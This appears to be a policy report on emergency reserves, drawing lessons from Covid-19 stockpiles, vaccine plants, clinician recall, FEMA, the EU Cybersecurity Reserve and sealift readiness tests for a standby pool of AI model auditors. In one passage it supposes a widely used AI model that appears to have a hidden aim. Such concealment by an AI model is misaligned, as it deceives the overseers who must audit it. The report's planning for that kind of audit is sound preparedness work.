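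HHS activated the Baltimore plant in June 2020 with an order worth $628 million, most of it to reserve manufacturing capacity. Emergent agreed to make vaccines for both AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, although the plant had little experience producing at that scale. A government adviser who reviewed the plans that month warned that Emergent didn't have enough trained staff and that officials would need to watch its quality control closely.

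News broke in March 2021 that Emergent had contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses. FDA inspectors who visited in April found poorly trained workers, inadequate cleaning, and a building whose size and design made contamination hard to prevent. They also saw security footage of staff moving unsealed bags of medical waste through the plant. Emergent hadn't investigated the contamination thoroughly, so nobody could be sure that other batches were unaffected. Production stopped until the end of July. The FDA released some of the Baltimore batches for use, but two committees of the House of Representatives concluded in May 2022 that Emergent's quality failures had led to the destruction of vaccine ingredients for nearly 400 million doses.

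The committees blamed inexperienced staff and high turnover, among other things. They also found that employees had removed quality-hold tags from containers shortly before an FDA visit in February 2021, apparently to avoid drawing attention. The government and Emergent ended the contract in November 2021, and in 2025 Emergent sold the plant to the Indian company Syngene for $36.5 million.

In Baltimore, the government had mainly maintained a building and its equipment. The vaccine workforce there had to grow quickly during the emergency while learning to make two new products at once. The former Novartis plant in North Carolina, now owned by CSL, makes influenza vaccine for sale every year, so its staff regularly practise most of what they would do in an influenza pandemic. But the plant specializes in influenza, and HHS turned to Baltimore and Texas for Covid-19 vaccines. Choosing between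 a flexible plant and a well-practised but specialized one resembles choosing between generalists and specialists for a pool of experts.

The European Union has tried to get both practice and variety through its EU FAB programme. In June 2023 the European Commission signed contracts with established vaccine makers with plants in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain. The EU pays up to €160 million a year, and the companies reserve capacity for 325 million doses a year. They must keep the production lines up to date and staffed, monitor their supply chains, store materials where necessary, and give the EU priority in an emergency. The maximum fee is about €0.49 a year for each dose of capacity, compared with the €15 to €20 that the EU reportedly paid for a dose of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine.

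EU FAB covers three kinds of vaccine (mRNA, viral vector and protein), which gives some protection against reserving the wrong kind. But if only one kind works against the next disease, the usable capacity will be much smaller than 325 million doses. The fee may also buy less extra production than it seems to, because a large manufacturer would presumably run its lines at full speed in a pandemic anyway. In that case the EU is paying mainly to get doses first, which could be well worth €160 million a year to Europe but wouldn't add to the world's supply. The contracts also date from after the Covid-19 emergency, so they haven't been tested in a comparable one.

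### What more money would have fixed

Underfunding, the usual explanation, only partly accounts for the US stockpile's failure to replace the 85 million N95 masks it sent out in 2009. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the stockpile's budget had not kept up with its growing responsibilities. But N95s cost about 85 cents each before the pandemic, so replacing them would have cost about $72 million. Renewing them every five years would have averaged about $14 million a year, not counting storage, or between 2 and 3% of an annual budget of around $600 million. In late 2019 the government added $170 million for smallpox vaccines and $169 million for anthrax antibiotics, so it could have replaced the masks if it had given them higher priority.

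Larger reserves would have needed a larger budget. Keeping 300 million N95s would have cost an average of about $51 million a year, and keeping 3.5 billion would have cost nearly $600 million, leaving nothing for any other threat. With more money, Britain could also have paid for a second warehouse, or for contracts with factories outside China.

Several of the failures had little to do with the size of the budget. Emergent had received plenty of money. The ventilators went without maintenance because of a contract dispute, although the government was willing to pay for the contract. Britain had no gowns because the decision to buy them took months. The experts who recommended purchases for the US stockpile didn't meet from 2018 to 2020, while their parent agency was reorganizing, so staff were still relying on a review from 2016.

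Extra money can also be less useful when a stockpile is mistargeted. American planners had not required any stock of diagnostic tests, because they expected to recognize influenza by its symptoms. With twice the budget and the same assumption, they would probably have bought more influenza drugs and still had no tests. Likewise, adding another 15 weeks' supply for hospitals to the British stockpile wouldn't have provided anything for care homes.

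The planners have a reasonable defence. Most outbreaks in the United States since 1900 have been influenza, and from 2005 Britain's risk register ranked an influenza pandemic as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. Anthrax drugs are impossible to find in a hurry, whereas anybody could buy masks. The Heritage Foundation's *2 Presidents, 2 Books, and the Origin and Intent* reports former managers' view that the US stockpile was meant to supplement the states' own supplies, not to equip the whole country for months. The same purchases would have looked wise if terrorists had released anthrax in 2020, and a single pandemic can't show that planners underestimated the probability of one.

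This defence works better for the anthrax drugs than for the missing masks. Anybody can buy masks in normal times, but planners needed to know whether that would hold in a pandemic. Suppose that buyers can find 95% of the masks they lack in an ordinary local shortage but only 10% in a worldwide one. A stored mask then prevents 5% of the loss from a missing mask in the first case and 90% in the second, so it is 18 times as valuable in the emergency it was bought for. Planners had been warned about this by official reviews after the 2009 pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, which stressed the need for domestic factories, and by a US government exercise in 2019, which predicted that other countries would keep supplies for themselves.

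British planners also knew of earlier epidemics that had spread through people without symptoms. It was sensible to prepare for influenza first, but much harder to justify planning for only one type and size of influenza pandemic.

Both governments have since made changes. The UK government (2026) replaced its 2011 influenza strategy in March. In the United States, the HHS Office of Inspector General lists all six recommendations from its audit as implemented by January 2025, including a strategic plan and a return to annual reviews. A new plan is an improvement on one from 2011 or 2016, but Britain already had a plan and regular supplier checks in 2019.

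### From goods to skilled teams

Some of this experience applies only to goods. Pills from one lot are nearly identical, so a laboratory can test a few and extend the expiry date for all of them. Experts vary more, so each member of a vetted pool would have to take a test. Testing only ten would give a rough estimate of how many others are ready but wouldn't identify them. The pool's managers could still use expiry dates, removing members after a year unless they passed an exercise on a current AI model.

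Rotation suits people better than goods, because a mask is used up once a nurse has worn it, while an auditor gains practice from a week of ordinary audits. The amount of ordinary work still limits rotation, just as hospitals can't rotate more masks than they use. If a company has enough ordinary work for 20 reservists a year, it can't keep 500 in practice this way.

Assuming that help will be available to buy is also a risk in alignment emergencies, and it could be even more dangerous when the help needed is a skilled team. If a widely used AI model appeared to have a hidden aim, its developer, its large customers and several governments might all look for interpretability specialists in the same week. Factories eventually increased the supply of masks, but nobody can train a specialist in two weeks. An institution that signs a standby contract with an auditing firm should ask how many other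 clients it has promised the same people, and what happens if they all call at once. Checking every six months that the firm still exists and employs auditors would repeat the British mistake.

The ventilators and the English warehouse show how neglected details can undermine a reserve. Someone has to be responsible for maintaining a standby pool every day of the year, including during handovers between contractors. Experts without accounts on the developer's systems are much like the pallets in the deep-freeze, held in reserve but not ready to use.

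Baltimore shows why a count of standby capacity should include trained staff. The bioreactors there were of little use without enough trained workers to run them cleanly, and reserved computing power is similarly limited by the number of people who can run an audit on it and notice when something has gone wrong. If each experienced auditor can properly supervise four newcomers, a company with ten such auditors can take on 40, however many are on the list. Adding more would risk spoiling evidence faster than anyone could check it.

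Emergency buying is a skill, and too few people in Britain had it. The Inquiry has recommended emergency training for at least 20% of the staff of each nation's central buying body for healthcare equipment, with yearly refresher courses, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. This would in effect create a reserve of skilled people inside a permanent organization. Ordinary purchasing should keep the common parts of the job fresh, but staff would practice the emergency parts, such as judging hundreds of unfamiliar suppliers in a few days, only once a year, whereas monthly sessions worked best for resuscitation.

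## Surge staffing in epidemics, disasters and cyberattacks

An organization that wants extra people in an emergency has to enrol them, check them, call them in, get them to work and find them something useful to do. It can lose people at every step, so the number enrolled may be many times the number who end up doing any work. The ready fraction covers only the steps up to the point where people could start, so it leaves out whether there is useful work for them. In June 2020, for example, England had thousands of contact tracers who could start at once but almost nobody for them to call.

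### Test and Trace

In May 2020 the British government signed contracts for 18,000 call handlers and 3,000 health professionals to trace contacts by telephone across England, which meant finding people who had been close to an infected person and asking them to stay at home. It launched the service, NHS Test and Trace, on 28 May. By 17 June the call handlers were actively working 1% of the time and the health professionals 4%, according to the National Audit Office's *The government’s approach to test and trace in England* (2020).

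The health department had very little information about how many tracers it would need, so a poor estimate is forgivable. The contract is harder to defend because it had no provision for changing the number of call handlers in the first three months, although the department quickly saw that it might have too many. When new clauses took effect on 17 August, the department immediately cut the number from 18,000 to 12,000. Even then, daily utilization ranged from 1% to 56% between August and October, against a target of 50%, and from 11% to 49% over the following winter and spring, according to the National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021). The target presumably left room for sudden peaks, so some idleness was intentional, but call handlers were idle more than planned.

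Although it had idle callers, the service reached only 66% of the close contacts it knew about up to early November, while the government's scientific advisers wanted at least 80%. Adding callers does little to reach people who don't answer the phone. Local authorities began to set up their own schemes for cases that the national service couldn't reach, and 60 had one by the end of October.

Test and Trace also ran short of laboratory capacity when schools and universities reopened in September. It had to ration tests and sent some people to sites hundreds of miles away. At the same time, it was paying idle call handlers who couldn't process swabs. An alignment reserve could have the same problem if it had 500 transcript readers and only two people who could examine the model's internals.

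An internal government review of 15 other countries found that some had hired private companies to expand testing, but none had done so for contact tracing, where they had generally built on existing public health staff. England might have had fewer idle tracers if it had started that way, though the service told the National Audit Office that it could only build up capacity centrally in the time available.

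### Retired clinicians

Britain's nursing regulator opened a temporary register on 27 March 2020, at first for nurses who had left the profession in the previous three years. NHS England (2020) tracked the response in a review of its plan for expanding the nursing workforce. About 73,000 people across the UK were eligible, and 14,251 had joined by July, including 11,834 who lived in England. Of those in England, 3,490 were ready for work and had their details sent to employers, but only 1,007 started work through the national programme. That is 29% of those whose details were sent to employers and 9% of all registrants in England. The last two figures exclude nurses who applied directly to a hospital.

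The programme counted a nurse as "deployed" once it had sent her details to an employer, even if nobody offered her a shift. On 14 April, MDDUS's *Significant response in plea to retired NHS staff* (2020) reported that nearly 5,000 former staff were "back on the front line" in England and that another 10,300 had passed their checks. By July, 15,245 people across all the clinical professions had passed their checks and the programme had "deployed" 8,755, but only 2,140 had found employment, according to an official answer to a parliamentary question reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The April figure probably counted names sent to employers. Anyone who used it to plan hospital staffing would have expected more than twice as many people as had found employment by July.

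The national process took 26.5 days on average from when the contractor Capita received a nurse's survey to when an employer received her details. At that speed, a two-week alignment emergency would typically be over before the employer could contact her. The survey also failed to record people's skills and available hours properly, so local staff had to ask them again. Forecasts showed that hospitals would need critical care nurses first, but the programme had no way to prioritise those nurses.

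Some national officials had another explanation, that hospitals turned out to need fewer people. London, which had higher demand than other regions, received 7% of the nurses' names but accounted for 11% of the nurses who started work. There was also little work at the Nightingales, the emergency hospitals the NHS built in conference centres and similar places. According to a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials expected London alone to need 7,488 critical care beds within two weeks, and they opened the first Nightingale eleven days after approving it. The staffing agency NHS Professionals assigned about 1,000 people to three Nightingales, and 171 of them worked there.

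Hospital nursing directors disagreed with the officials. They told the NHS England reviewers that they would have employed more returners if they had known more about them. The Royal College of Surgeons of Edinburgh's *Bringing Returning Doctors into the Workforce, GMC Survey Results* (2020) pointed out that there was plenty of other work by June 2020, because hospitals were restarting normal services and their own staff needed leave or had to isolate. Tonkin's *‘Almost superhuman’ staff saved NHS from Covid disaster, inquiry finds* (2026) reports that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that recruitment and the recall of retired staff had not supplied enough people for critical care. Both sides could be right, since a hospital can be very short of intensive care nurses and still have no work for a retired health visitor.

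Similarly, the Royal College of Physicians said that 28,000 doctors had made themselves available but only 14%, or about 3,900, were working. That is more than the official July figure for all professions, perhaps because many doctors went straight to a hospital they knew. The recall became more useful with time. NHS England's *Clinicians considering a return to the NHS* gives a later total for the national programme of more than 4,000 clinicians, some of whom worked as vaccinators.

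### People who already knew the workplace

NHS Professionals kept separate figures for people whom a hospital had already approved, typically former employees, and for strangers. In the first group, 7,153 people were ready for work, and the 4,866 who were deployed did 134,458 shifts, or about 19 for every person ready. Among the strangers, 3,001 people were ready and new to the NHS, and the agency booked 18,196 shifts for them, or about six each. Familiarity probably explains some of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the first group included many healthcare assistants and consisted largely of people keen to return to their old employer. Some returners gave up because they felt overwhelmed when ward staff, who didn't know they had been away, gave them a normal number of patients.

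Hospitals absorbed far more nursing students than retired nurses. By 3 July about half of England's 42,000 second- and third-year students had started extended placements. Universities and hospitals arranged placements every year, so they already had the contacts and procedures. The extended placements still took time to arrange, and most students started after the peak in April and May.

In a survey of 11 nursing directors, redeployment within the organization provided more than 75% of the increase in nurses in Covid-19 areas. Hospitals could do this because they had postponed operations and other non-urgent care. A research team that has agreed to drop its projects and read transcripts in an emergency would be a similar reserve. Its members would already have accounts, passes and colleagues who know their strengths, but their own work would stop while they helped. NHS England also warned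 that hospitals probably couldn't stop so much other care in a second wave, and an AI company may not be willing to stop its research twice in one year.

An organization can absorb outside help quickly if the helpers are already trained. St John Ambulance, a first-aid charity, gave about 120,000 hours of help to emergency departments and hospitals and about as many to the ambulance service. In 2022 the NHS gave it a multi-year contract because the extra capacity had proved useful all year round.

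After the attacks of 11 September 2001, doctors and nurses came to help in New York, and officials had no quick way to confirm who they were. The US Medical Reserve Corps, founded the next year, enrols volunteers in local units that can verify their licences and train them before an emergency. In the early 2020s it had around 800 units and more than 200,000 enrolled volunteers. Far fewer would be available in an epidemic, because members can refuse a call and a hospital nurse on the list may already be working extra shifts for her employer. Similarly, Britain's temporary register gained 1,718 nurses trained overseas, but many already worked for the NHS in other roles, so the headcount hardly rose.

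The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* recommended that governments plan for the number and type of extra staff, and for recruiting and training them. It also recommended that hospitals test their expansion plans in exercises and review them every three years. A review every three years is probably often enough for a hospital ward, but a list of AI auditing skills would be out of date long before then.

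### FEMA's reservists and borrowed staff

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) leads the US government's response to disasters. Besides permanent staff, it employs reservists, who work when it calls them up, and full-time temporary staff known as CORE employees. If these are not enough, it can ask for the Surge Capacity Force, which consists of volunteers from other federal agencies.

Hurricanes Helene and Milton hit the south-eastern United States less than two weeks apart in autumn 2024. FEMA deployed 13,500 people, more than ever before, and some of them weren't fully trained for the work. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) reports that in November only 4% of the staff who normally provide FEMA's main support in the field were available. FEMA was already using many of the others, so the 4% doesn't measure how many were ready to serve. At the start of the 2025 hurricane season, 15%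 were available, or 12% according to another GAO account, again mostly because the rest were working on earlier disasters. A reserve can have low availability because its members have forgotten their skills, refuse to come, or are already deployed, and each cause needs a different remedy.

FEMA had also been short of people before the hurricanes. In late 2021 it had about 35% fewer staff than it needed. Of its 23 cadres, or groups of staff who do the same type of work, 13 were less than 70% full in October 2023, but only nine were by November 2024. People were still leaving, in part because of burnout. GAO had reported in 2020 that many responders were declining deployments because they were exhausted or conditions in the field were severe. Frequent deployments keep responders' skills fresh but can also lead them to quit.

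FEMA also had trouble deciding when to reduce its capacity. Early in 2025, when fewer survivors were calling, it cut the extra support for its call centres by about half. After floods in Texas killed more than 130 people that July, survivors faced long waits and unanswered calls. Test and Trace had kept too many call handlers because its contract didn't allow cuts, whereas FEMA made cuts it couldn't reverse fast enough. A contract for standby staff should therefore specify how quickly staffing can increase again after a cut.

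The cuts of 2025 and 2026 affected all of FEMA. In the fiscal year ending in September 2025, 4,321 people left, about 17% of the workforce and 55% more than the year before. Another 2,545 left between October and mid-May, while FEMA hired only 134. These figures include all types of employee, so they don't show how many reservists left. In about a year FEMA lost 58 of its usual 95 to 100 senior executives. In early 2026 it let 152 of 778 expiring CORE appointments lapse, and by May it had begun offering new appointments to the people who had held them. GAO found that FEMA made these decisions without first analysing what staff it needed.

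The Surge Capacity Force shrank at the same time. FEMA expected about 240 of the force's volunteers to be available for the 2026 hurricane season, compared with 600 in 2025, because the agencies that lend them had cut their staff too. This is a common-cause failure, since one policy reduced both FEMA and its backup. An AI company that relies on auditors from other AI companies would run the same risk if investors forced the whole industry to cut costs.

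FEMA responded partly by giving every employee a title in its disaster workforce, starting in 2025. Some of these employees may be useful, but a title doesn't give them experience in work such as running a shelter, and FEMA hadn't assessed whether the policy would leave it with enough capacity.

Borrowed responders also leave their regular work behind. The US Environmental Protection Agency has 210 to 260 coordinators who go to disaster scenes. GAO reports that sending them caused backlogs in their main job, dealing with spills of oil and hazardous materials. The Atlantic Council's *National preparedness starts at the state level* describes a similar conflict in West Virginia, which had sent a large part of its National Guard to Washington while communities at home were recovering from floods.

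### Where people dropped out

The schemes counted steps differently, so the table is better for finding large losses within a row than for comparing rows. Dashes mark steps without a comparable figure.

| Scheme | Enrolled or eligible | Vetted | Called or matched | Started work | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace call handlers, June 2020 | 18,000 | – | – | 18,000 under contract | 1% of the time |
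| Test and Trace health professionals, June 2020 | 3,000 | – | – | 3,000 under contract | 4% of the time |
| Former nurses in England, July 2020 | 11,834 | 3,490 | 3,490 | 1,007 | – |
| All returning clinicians in the national programme, July 2020 | – | 15,245 | 8,755 | 2,140 | – |
| Returning doctors | 28,000 | – | – | About 3,900 | – |
| Temporary staff approved by a hospital in advance | – | 7,153 | – | 4,866 | 134,458 shifts |
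| Temporary staff without prior approval | 9,236 | 4,224 | 3,630 | – | 18,196 shifts by those new to the NHS |
| Nursing students in England, July 2020 | 42,000 | – | – | About 21,000 | – |
| FEMA staff, autumn 2024 | About 24,000 | – | – | 13,500 | – |
| Surge Capacity Force, 2026 season | About 240 expected | – | – | – | – |

The figures in the "Started work" column can mislead too, because people who start work may have little to do. Judged only by deployments, NHS Professionals' recruitment for Test and Trace would look like the best scheme in England, as it sent the service 8,652 (94%) of the 9,238 people it had recruited and checked. But at one point the service kept its health professionals busy for only 4% of the time.

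### Whether the permanent staff are the limit

Newcomers need someone to show them the systems, answer questions and check their work. If A newcomers can start, C experienced people can each supervise s of them, and there is enough work for D, then the number an organization can usefully employ is the smallest of A, s × C and D. Permanent staff numbers may usually set the limit, in which case s × C is usually the smallest.

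The limit in both Test and Trace and the Nightingale hospitals was the amount of work (D). Among the recalled nurses, most losses occurred before anyone reached a ward, so the limit was mainly A, though in some places it may have been D. The nursing directors who said they would have hired more had some reason to blame the national programme, but the 26.5-day delay doesn't depend on their opinion. In autumn 2024, FEMA was running out of people to send.

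There is still good evidence that supervision can limit how many surge staff an organization can use. Returners left wards that gave them no extra support, and redeployed nurses strained the colleagues who had to supervise them. The planners of the London Nightingale arranged its beds in open rows so that fewer senior staff could oversee more junior ones. The clearest case is the Gulf War brigades, which took up almost 9,000 full-time personnel while they trained. Most schemes lost so many people early on that they never tested how many their permanent staff could absorb. If all 11,834 nurses had arrived in April, hospitals might have run out of supervisors.

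Supervision probably matters most when the work takes judgement and mistakes are hard to see. A call handler can follow a script after a short course, and a supervisor can check a sample of calls. Someone examining a model's internals for the first time needs an expert nearby, much like a nurse returning to intensive care.

What limits the number of experts at work can also change during an emergency. Suppose an agency has 60 experts ready and enough work for all of them, but its ten auditors can supervise only 40. If access checks allow only 15 experts to start in the first week, an eleventh auditor wouldn't help until the second week. The agency would do better to finish the checks before an emergency.

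Newcomers may reduce the team's total output at first. If each one takes up a quarter of an auditor's day, four of them take up one auditor's whole day. While they are still learning and work at a fifth of an auditor's speed, the four together do the work of only 0.8 auditors, so the agency loses by having them. Once they reach half an auditor's speed, they do the work of two auditors, a net gain of one. In an emergency lasting three days, it might be better to call only people who have worked with the team before.

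### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve completes some of the slow steps in advance. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created the reserve as a pool of private security companies that help after major cyberattacks. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs it and buys the companies' services ahead of time. According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, the companies must pass an ownership check. Member states or their nationals must control them, directly or indirectly, although owners from certain other countries are also acceptable. A reserve of model auditors might similarly check that no rival AI company owns or largely finances the auditing firm.

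A company under attack can't call on the Reserve directly. National cyber crisis authorities and national incident response teams send requests to ENISA, while CERT-EU, the EU's response team, does so on behalf of EU institutions. According to the European Commission, recipients may be in critical sectors such as health and energy. Requiring requests to go through a public authority should prevent trivial ones but delays help. It would also be a problem in an alignment emergency if the developer were reluctant to admit that it needed help, so a regulator should be able to make the request without the developer's agreement.

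Some countries outside the EU can also use the Reserve. Moldova gained access first, in 2025, according to The Record's *EU grants Ukraine access to cybersecurity reserve for major attacks*. Ukraine followed in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026). Access only gives a country the right to ask for help. Neither ENISA nor the Commission appears to have announced an activation, so it is still unknown how fast the companies would arrive or how many people they would send.

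The budget is €36 million over three years, or €12 million a year. If a day of an expert's time cost €1,500 (an invented figure), that would buy 8,000 days a year, the equivalent of about 36 full-time staff. If a large incident took 20 experts four weeks, the Reserve could handle 20 a year, which seems reasonable if they are spread out. But an attack that hit ten countries in the same week would require 200 experts at once, when the companies' private customers would probably be calling them too. The ownership check, which vets companies for trustworthiness, doesn't establish whether their staff will be free.

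The Act also provides for reviews of major incidents to draw lessons from them, according to the legal text on EUR-Lex. A reserve that publishes such reviews could record how many experts it called, when they arrived and what they did, which would fill gaps in most rows of the table.

The most useful feature for an alignment reserve is that ENISA can convert unused services into preparedness work, meaning help with preventing incidents and getting ready to respond to them, if the contract allows it. The EU then gets something for its money in a quiet year. The work could also help the responders. An expert who has spent a week testing a hospital's network knows its systems and staff, and would return more like a temporary worker the hospital had already approved than like a stranger. Auditors who used their spare days to audit a developer's current model would get their accounts working,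 meet the permanent team and practise on up-to-date systems.

Conversion creates a timing problem. Days that an institution spends on preparation in March are gone if an emergency comes in October, but if it saves them all until December, it may have to use them on whatever work is available. Two overlapping contracts could avoid this. Suppose the institution buys 120 auditor days in a contract running from January to December and another 120 in one running from July to June, and converts each contract's days only in its last two months. The second contract is still untouched in November and December, as is the first in May and June. The institution always has at least 120 days in reserve, yet it can use all 240 every year.

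The contracts should also name the people who would respond and require them to do the preparatory audits. Otherwise a firm could send junior staff to do the audits and keep its best auditors for other clients, and the people who came in an emergency would not know the institution.

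## What readiness tests reveal and miss

Managers can estimate a reserve's ready fraction in four ways, though people can game all of them. They can ask the people who maintain the reserve, talk through an imaginary emergency, hold an announced drill, or activate part of the reserve without warning.

| Evidence | What it measures | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What those responsible believe, or will admit | Leave faults out, or pick a lenient definition of "ready" |
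| Tabletop exercise | Whether people know the plan and who decides what | Write a convenient scenario, or assume that supplies and staff will appear |
| Announced drill | The best performance after preparation | Repair things just beforehand, borrow staff, send the strongest unit |
| No-notice activation | What works on an ordinary day | Leak the date, or list weak items as "under repair" so that nobody calls them |

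The Ready Reserve Force is a fleet of former merchant ships that the US government keeps to carry military equipment overseas. It allows an unusually good comparison because it has been through a wartime call-up, a mass surprise test and several audits.

### Cargo ships in the Gulf War

The ships of the Ready Reserve Force sit in port, mostly with their engines off, and private companies maintain them for the Maritime Administration. In 1990 the military called on 78 of the 96 ships for the Gulf War. GAO's *Ready Reserve Force* (1994) reports that only 25% were ready on time. Sixteen ships that GAO examined more closely were an average of 11.6 days late.

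More than half of the activated ships had never run since joining the reserve, so there had been little chance to find their faults. Officials knew that one of five similar ships had a newly overhauled engine but weren't sure which. Some ships had to wait because the local shipyards couldn't take them all at once. One crew, new to its ship, couldn't keep the steam engine running after leaving port, and the ship had to be towed back. Shipyard workers who had helped activate the ship then restored the engine within 30 minutes.

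The Maritime Administration spent heavily on repairs during and after the war, and in 1993 the military activated six ships without warning. All six were on time or early. Five of them had taken ten days on average to activate for the war, and this time they took three to four. But those five had been idle for only about seven months since their war service and had received almost $30 million of work, so their results are weak evidence of how a ship idle for five years would perform. Officials couldn't tell GAO how long the improvement would last. Keeping a ship ready to sail in four or five days now cost about $3 million a year, compared with $800,000 for an average ship before the war.

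By then the ships were readier than the railways that were supposed to bring their cargo. During the Gulf War, poor track had limited trains at one Army base to 10 miles per hour. The Army held exercises, but one in 1993 moved only 474 of a brigade task force's 1,975 pieces of equipment, and none had moved a whole division. GAO also found that the Defense Department wanted 63 ships ready within five days, although its own computer model showed a need for only 14 in that time.

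### Reported readiness and the surprise test of 2019

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of Surge Sealift Readiness Reporting* (2020) compared two years of ship inspections with what the Military Sealift Command had reported about its 15 reserve ships. Inspectors had found 32 faults that, by the auditors' reading of the rules, required the most serious kind of report, but the contractors running the ships filed one in only four cases. The Benavidez remained listed as available for 43 days despite major faults. The Maritime Administration's contractors graded their 35 ships by different definitions, and one was listed as available for 99 days with a fault that would have disqualified it under the Command's rules.

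The Command hadn't checked the grades because it thought each captain was best placed to judge the ship. The captains probably knew their ships best, but their reports came through companies whose contracts required them to keep the ships ready. Even when one contractor reported a serious engine fault, the Command failed to update the ship's status.

Military officials disputed some of this, saying that a "major" finding doesn't always stop a ship from sailing and that the auditors had misunderstood the engineering. For example, after inspectors found sheared turbocharger bolts on the Benavidez, the Command said an expert had ruled the ship still fit for its mission, but it never produced the ruling. Three ships were available more often than the Command had reported, so the errors did not always overstate availability. The figure of four out of 32 is therefore better evidence that contractors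 ignored the reporting rules than that 28 ships would have failed.

The Army's readiness assessments had similar problems. GAO found that unreliable data on unit readiness had made it harder to choose support forces for the Gulf War, and that weak training evaluation reports may have led to unrealistic expectations of the roundout brigades.

In September 2019 the US Transportation Command ordered 33 ships from the two fleets, without notice, to find crews, leave their berths and go to sea. In early October, a report carried by George Washington University said the fleet had done "pretty well". *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (The Maritime Executive, 2019) reports that 27 of the 33 ships (82%) were ready for sea within five days, just above the 80% target.

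The official after-action report also used a harsher measure, which gCaptain's *Turbo Activation 19-Plus* describes. Only 63.9% of the fleet had been ready for tasking, and the score for performance at sea was 77.8%. Multiplying these by the 81.8% that were ready for sea gives 40.7%, against a goal of having 85% of the fleet available. Out of every 100 ships in the fleet, about 64 could have been called, 52 would have been ready on time, and 41 would also have performed properly at sea.

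None of the large vehicle carriers completed its speed trial. The Fisher reached only 18 knots because its turbocharger bolts had sheared, though auditors had found it to be one of three ships available more often than reported. The Benavidez ran hot and reached 16.4 knots. The Mendonca can carry an armoured brigade's equipment on its own, including 87 tanks, but its engine trouble raised doubts about whether it should cross an ocean.

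The public can't calculate the exact gap between reported and actual readiness because the fleet's reported capacity is classified. But the choice of denominator alone can change the readiness rate from 82% to 41%. Anyone who tests a vetted pool should draw names from everyone enrolled, including people who have said they are busy, and count those people as not ready.

### Repairs after the test

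The Navy already had a plan for the ageing fleet when the test took place. In 2018 it had told Congress it would extend the lives of 31 ships, buy about 26 used ones and build new ones. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Navy Efforts to Recapitalize Surge Sealift Vessels* (2025) found that by February 2025 the Navy had extended the lives of six ships, bought seven and not started building any. In April 2020, seven months after the test, officials cut the planned extensions from 31 to eight because old ships cost more and more to maintain without becoming readier. Congress limited purchases of foreign-built ships and rejected five Navy proposals to lift the limit. The Inspector General recommended a yearly review of the plan with realistic milestones. The Navy disagreed, saying it already held such reviews, but supplied no documents to show this.

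Readiness remained a worry. *Top Concern of Transcom Is Sealift and Air Refueling* (2024) quotes Transportation Command's leader telling Congress that the fleet's age was "dragging readiness rates to alarming levels". In *Statement of General Randall Reed* (2026), her successor reported more progress. Fourteen ships were retiring in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and the fleet had made up much of the loss by taking over ships the Army had used to store equipment at sea. Three of the seven ships bought used were in service. Another 11 ships will retire between 2027 and 2031, so the relief may be short. Turbo Fusion, a 2026 exercise that included one of the newly bought ships, went well at four ports over more than 75 days. The U.S. Army's *America's Achilles' Heel* warns that the difficulties the exercise exposed would become far worse in a large war, when the Army might need to load about 50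 ships.

The surprise test exposed in a few days a shortage of ships that two years of self-reports had obscured, but it couldn't fix the shortage. It may have helped planners most, because they could stop counting on the full fleet.

### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

Exercise Cygnus rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Britain on 18–20 October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from governments, the health service and local emergency forums, according to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017). The events were simulated, so participants did not have to find nurses or deliver gowns. Even so, Public Health England concluded that some key areas lacked the capacity to bring in extra resources, and local responders doubted that social care could cope if hospitals discharged patients early to free beds.

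The report, dated nine months after the exercise, suggested that "the appropriate organisations" review the lessons to see whether further action was needed. The Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus* later said that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and taken them forward, which does not necessarily mean that they were completed. In Scotland, eight of the 22, including fitting masks to staff and expanding social care, were incomplete when Covid-19 arrived more than three years after the exercise, according to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the lessons had been kept secret from local government, Peters reports in *Lloyd*.

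Crimson Contagion, the American exercise, left less time to act on its findings. Its main part ran on 13–16 August 2019, after preparatory sessions that began in January, according to the City of Chicago. In the scenario, tourists spread a new influenza from China, and forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. Government Technology mentions a draft report that described widespread confusion at the federal level. The final version, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated January 2020, after the real pandemic had begun. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, said that the administration did little about many of the lessons. Five months was too little time to build mask factories, but the government could have settled which agency was in charge.

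Both exercises used influenza, which limited what they could find. A team that rehearses the scenario in its own plan can discover that the plan is unfinished, but it can't easily discover that the plan is for the wrong disease. Hallett has since recommended that British governments publish each exercise's findings within three months and, within six months, an action plan that names who will do what. Recommendations also go unimplemented outside health. In 2026, GAO reported that more than 150 of its nearly 200 recommendations on US military readiness still needed action, although the Defense Department had generally agreed with them.

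### Standby power plants in Winter Storm Elliott

Penalties are another way to get honest promises of readiness. PJM, which runs the electricity grid for about 65 million people in the eastern United States, pays power plants to be available when it needs them. After 22% of its capacity failed in a cold spell in January 2014, PJM introduced heavy penalties for plants that didn't deliver, but about 24% still failed on 24 December 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott.

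A plant earned about $50 a day for each megawatt it promised, or $18,250 a year, and owed about $3,000 for each megawatt-hour it failed to supply. Six hours of failure could therefore cost it about a year's fees. PJM billed plant owners about $1.8 billion, which a settlement later cut to about $1.2 billion. Charges like these can't make a frozen plant run during the emergency, and they can exceed what an owner is able to pay. One owner, Lincoln Power, filed for bankruptcy.

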